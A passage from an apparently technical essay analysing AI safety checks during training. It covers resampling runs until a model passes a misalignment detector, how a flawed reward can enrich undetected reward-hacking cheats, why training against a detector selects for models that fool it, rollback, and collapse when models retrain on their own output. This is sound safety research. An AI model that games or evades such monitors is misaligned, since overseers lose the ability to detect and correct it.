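A developer can also test models during training and discard those that fail. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs end unsafe, and the check catches a fraction $q$ of unsafe models while wrongly rejecting a fraction $u$ of safe ones. If the developer repeats the training with new random choices until a model passes, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)(1-u)} .$$

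The procedure samples from the original distribution, conditioned on passing the check, so how much it lowers the risk depends on how well the check detects failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on failures unlike those they had trained on. A guard model caught 44.1% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the best combination of methods caught 56.3%. If a check on whole models had the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would reduce a 1% risk to 0.57% or 0.45%. Repeating the check helps only if it doesn't miss the same failures each time.

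Conditioning on passing a check is dangerous when the drift itself leads to failure. Suppose that a flawed reward makes 98.9% of runs learn a cheat that the check detects, 0.1% learn a version it misses, and 1% learn to do the task honestly. The developer needs about 91 attempts on average to get a model that passes. Keeping only the models that pass raises the share of hidden cheats from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11.

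Resampling after a failed check is still much safer than training against the check. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, points out that resampling preserves the original distribution's relation between passing and being aligned. Gradient steps that reward passing select for models that fool the detector. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment, so in practice developers must decide which ones to hold back. Each one held back preserves a way to measure alignment, but the developer has to retrain when a model fails. A developer who rewrites the reward after every failed check also lets the check influence training, so the formula above no longer applies exactly.

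Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint takes less compute than starting again, but the new attempt isn't independent of the old one. If the run was already drifting towards the failure at that checkpoint, most new attempts will fail in the same way. If the developer instead replaces each failing run with a copy of a passing one, the runs settle into the quasi-stationary distribution of the region where runs pass, as the walkers do in the Fleming–Viot method.

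Rollback shortens visits but doesn't prevent them, because a check can fail only after the run has entered the detectable part of the failure region. With a check every 1,000 steps, an unsafe agent could act for up to 1,000 steps before the developer removes it.

### Models retrained on their own output

The methods so far assume the data come from outside the model. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study what happens when a model repeatedly generates $M$ examples and is refitted to them. They analyse exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson.

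In a model whose only parameter is the probability $x$ of giving an unsafe answer, refitting by maximum likelihood sets $x$ to the share of unsafe answers in the sample. On average this share equals the old $x$, so $x$ changes only through noise and does not drift back towards its original value. If a sample contains no unsafe answers, $x$ becomes 0 and stays there. If it contains only unsafe answers, $x$ becomes 1 and stays there. Every sequence of retrainings ends in one of these absorbing states. Because the average of $x$ never changes, a model that starts at $x=1\%$ has a 1% chance of ending up always unsafe and a 99% chance of ending up never unsafe.

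Outside data can restore a stationary distribution. If each round adds $m$ examples from a fixed source $q$, the Fokker–Planck equation gives

$$\pi(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)^{2}\,e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)} ,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from the source and $p_0$ is the prior, if the fitting uses one. The number of self-generated examples doesn't appear, so even one outside example per round can prevent the collapse, however large $M$ is. Simulations of a model of interacting magnetic spins matched this formula. A prior alone isn't always enough, though. In a Poisson model with an exponential prior, the mean still fell to zero unless there were outside data.

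Preventing collapse is a weak form of safety. Suppose 1% of the outside answers are unsafe and there is no prior. With one outside example per round, the model's long-run average rate of unsafe answers is also 1%, but in about 0.4% of rounds more than half of its answers are unsafe. With 100 outside examples per round, the share of such rounds falls below $10^{-57}$.

Collapse is also slow. In the simulations, it took a number of rounds proportional to $M$, so with a million examples per round, noise alone would take on the order of a million rounds to cause it. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory allows for. Over the few rounds a laboratory would run, any systematic error in the retraining would probably move the model much further than this noise.
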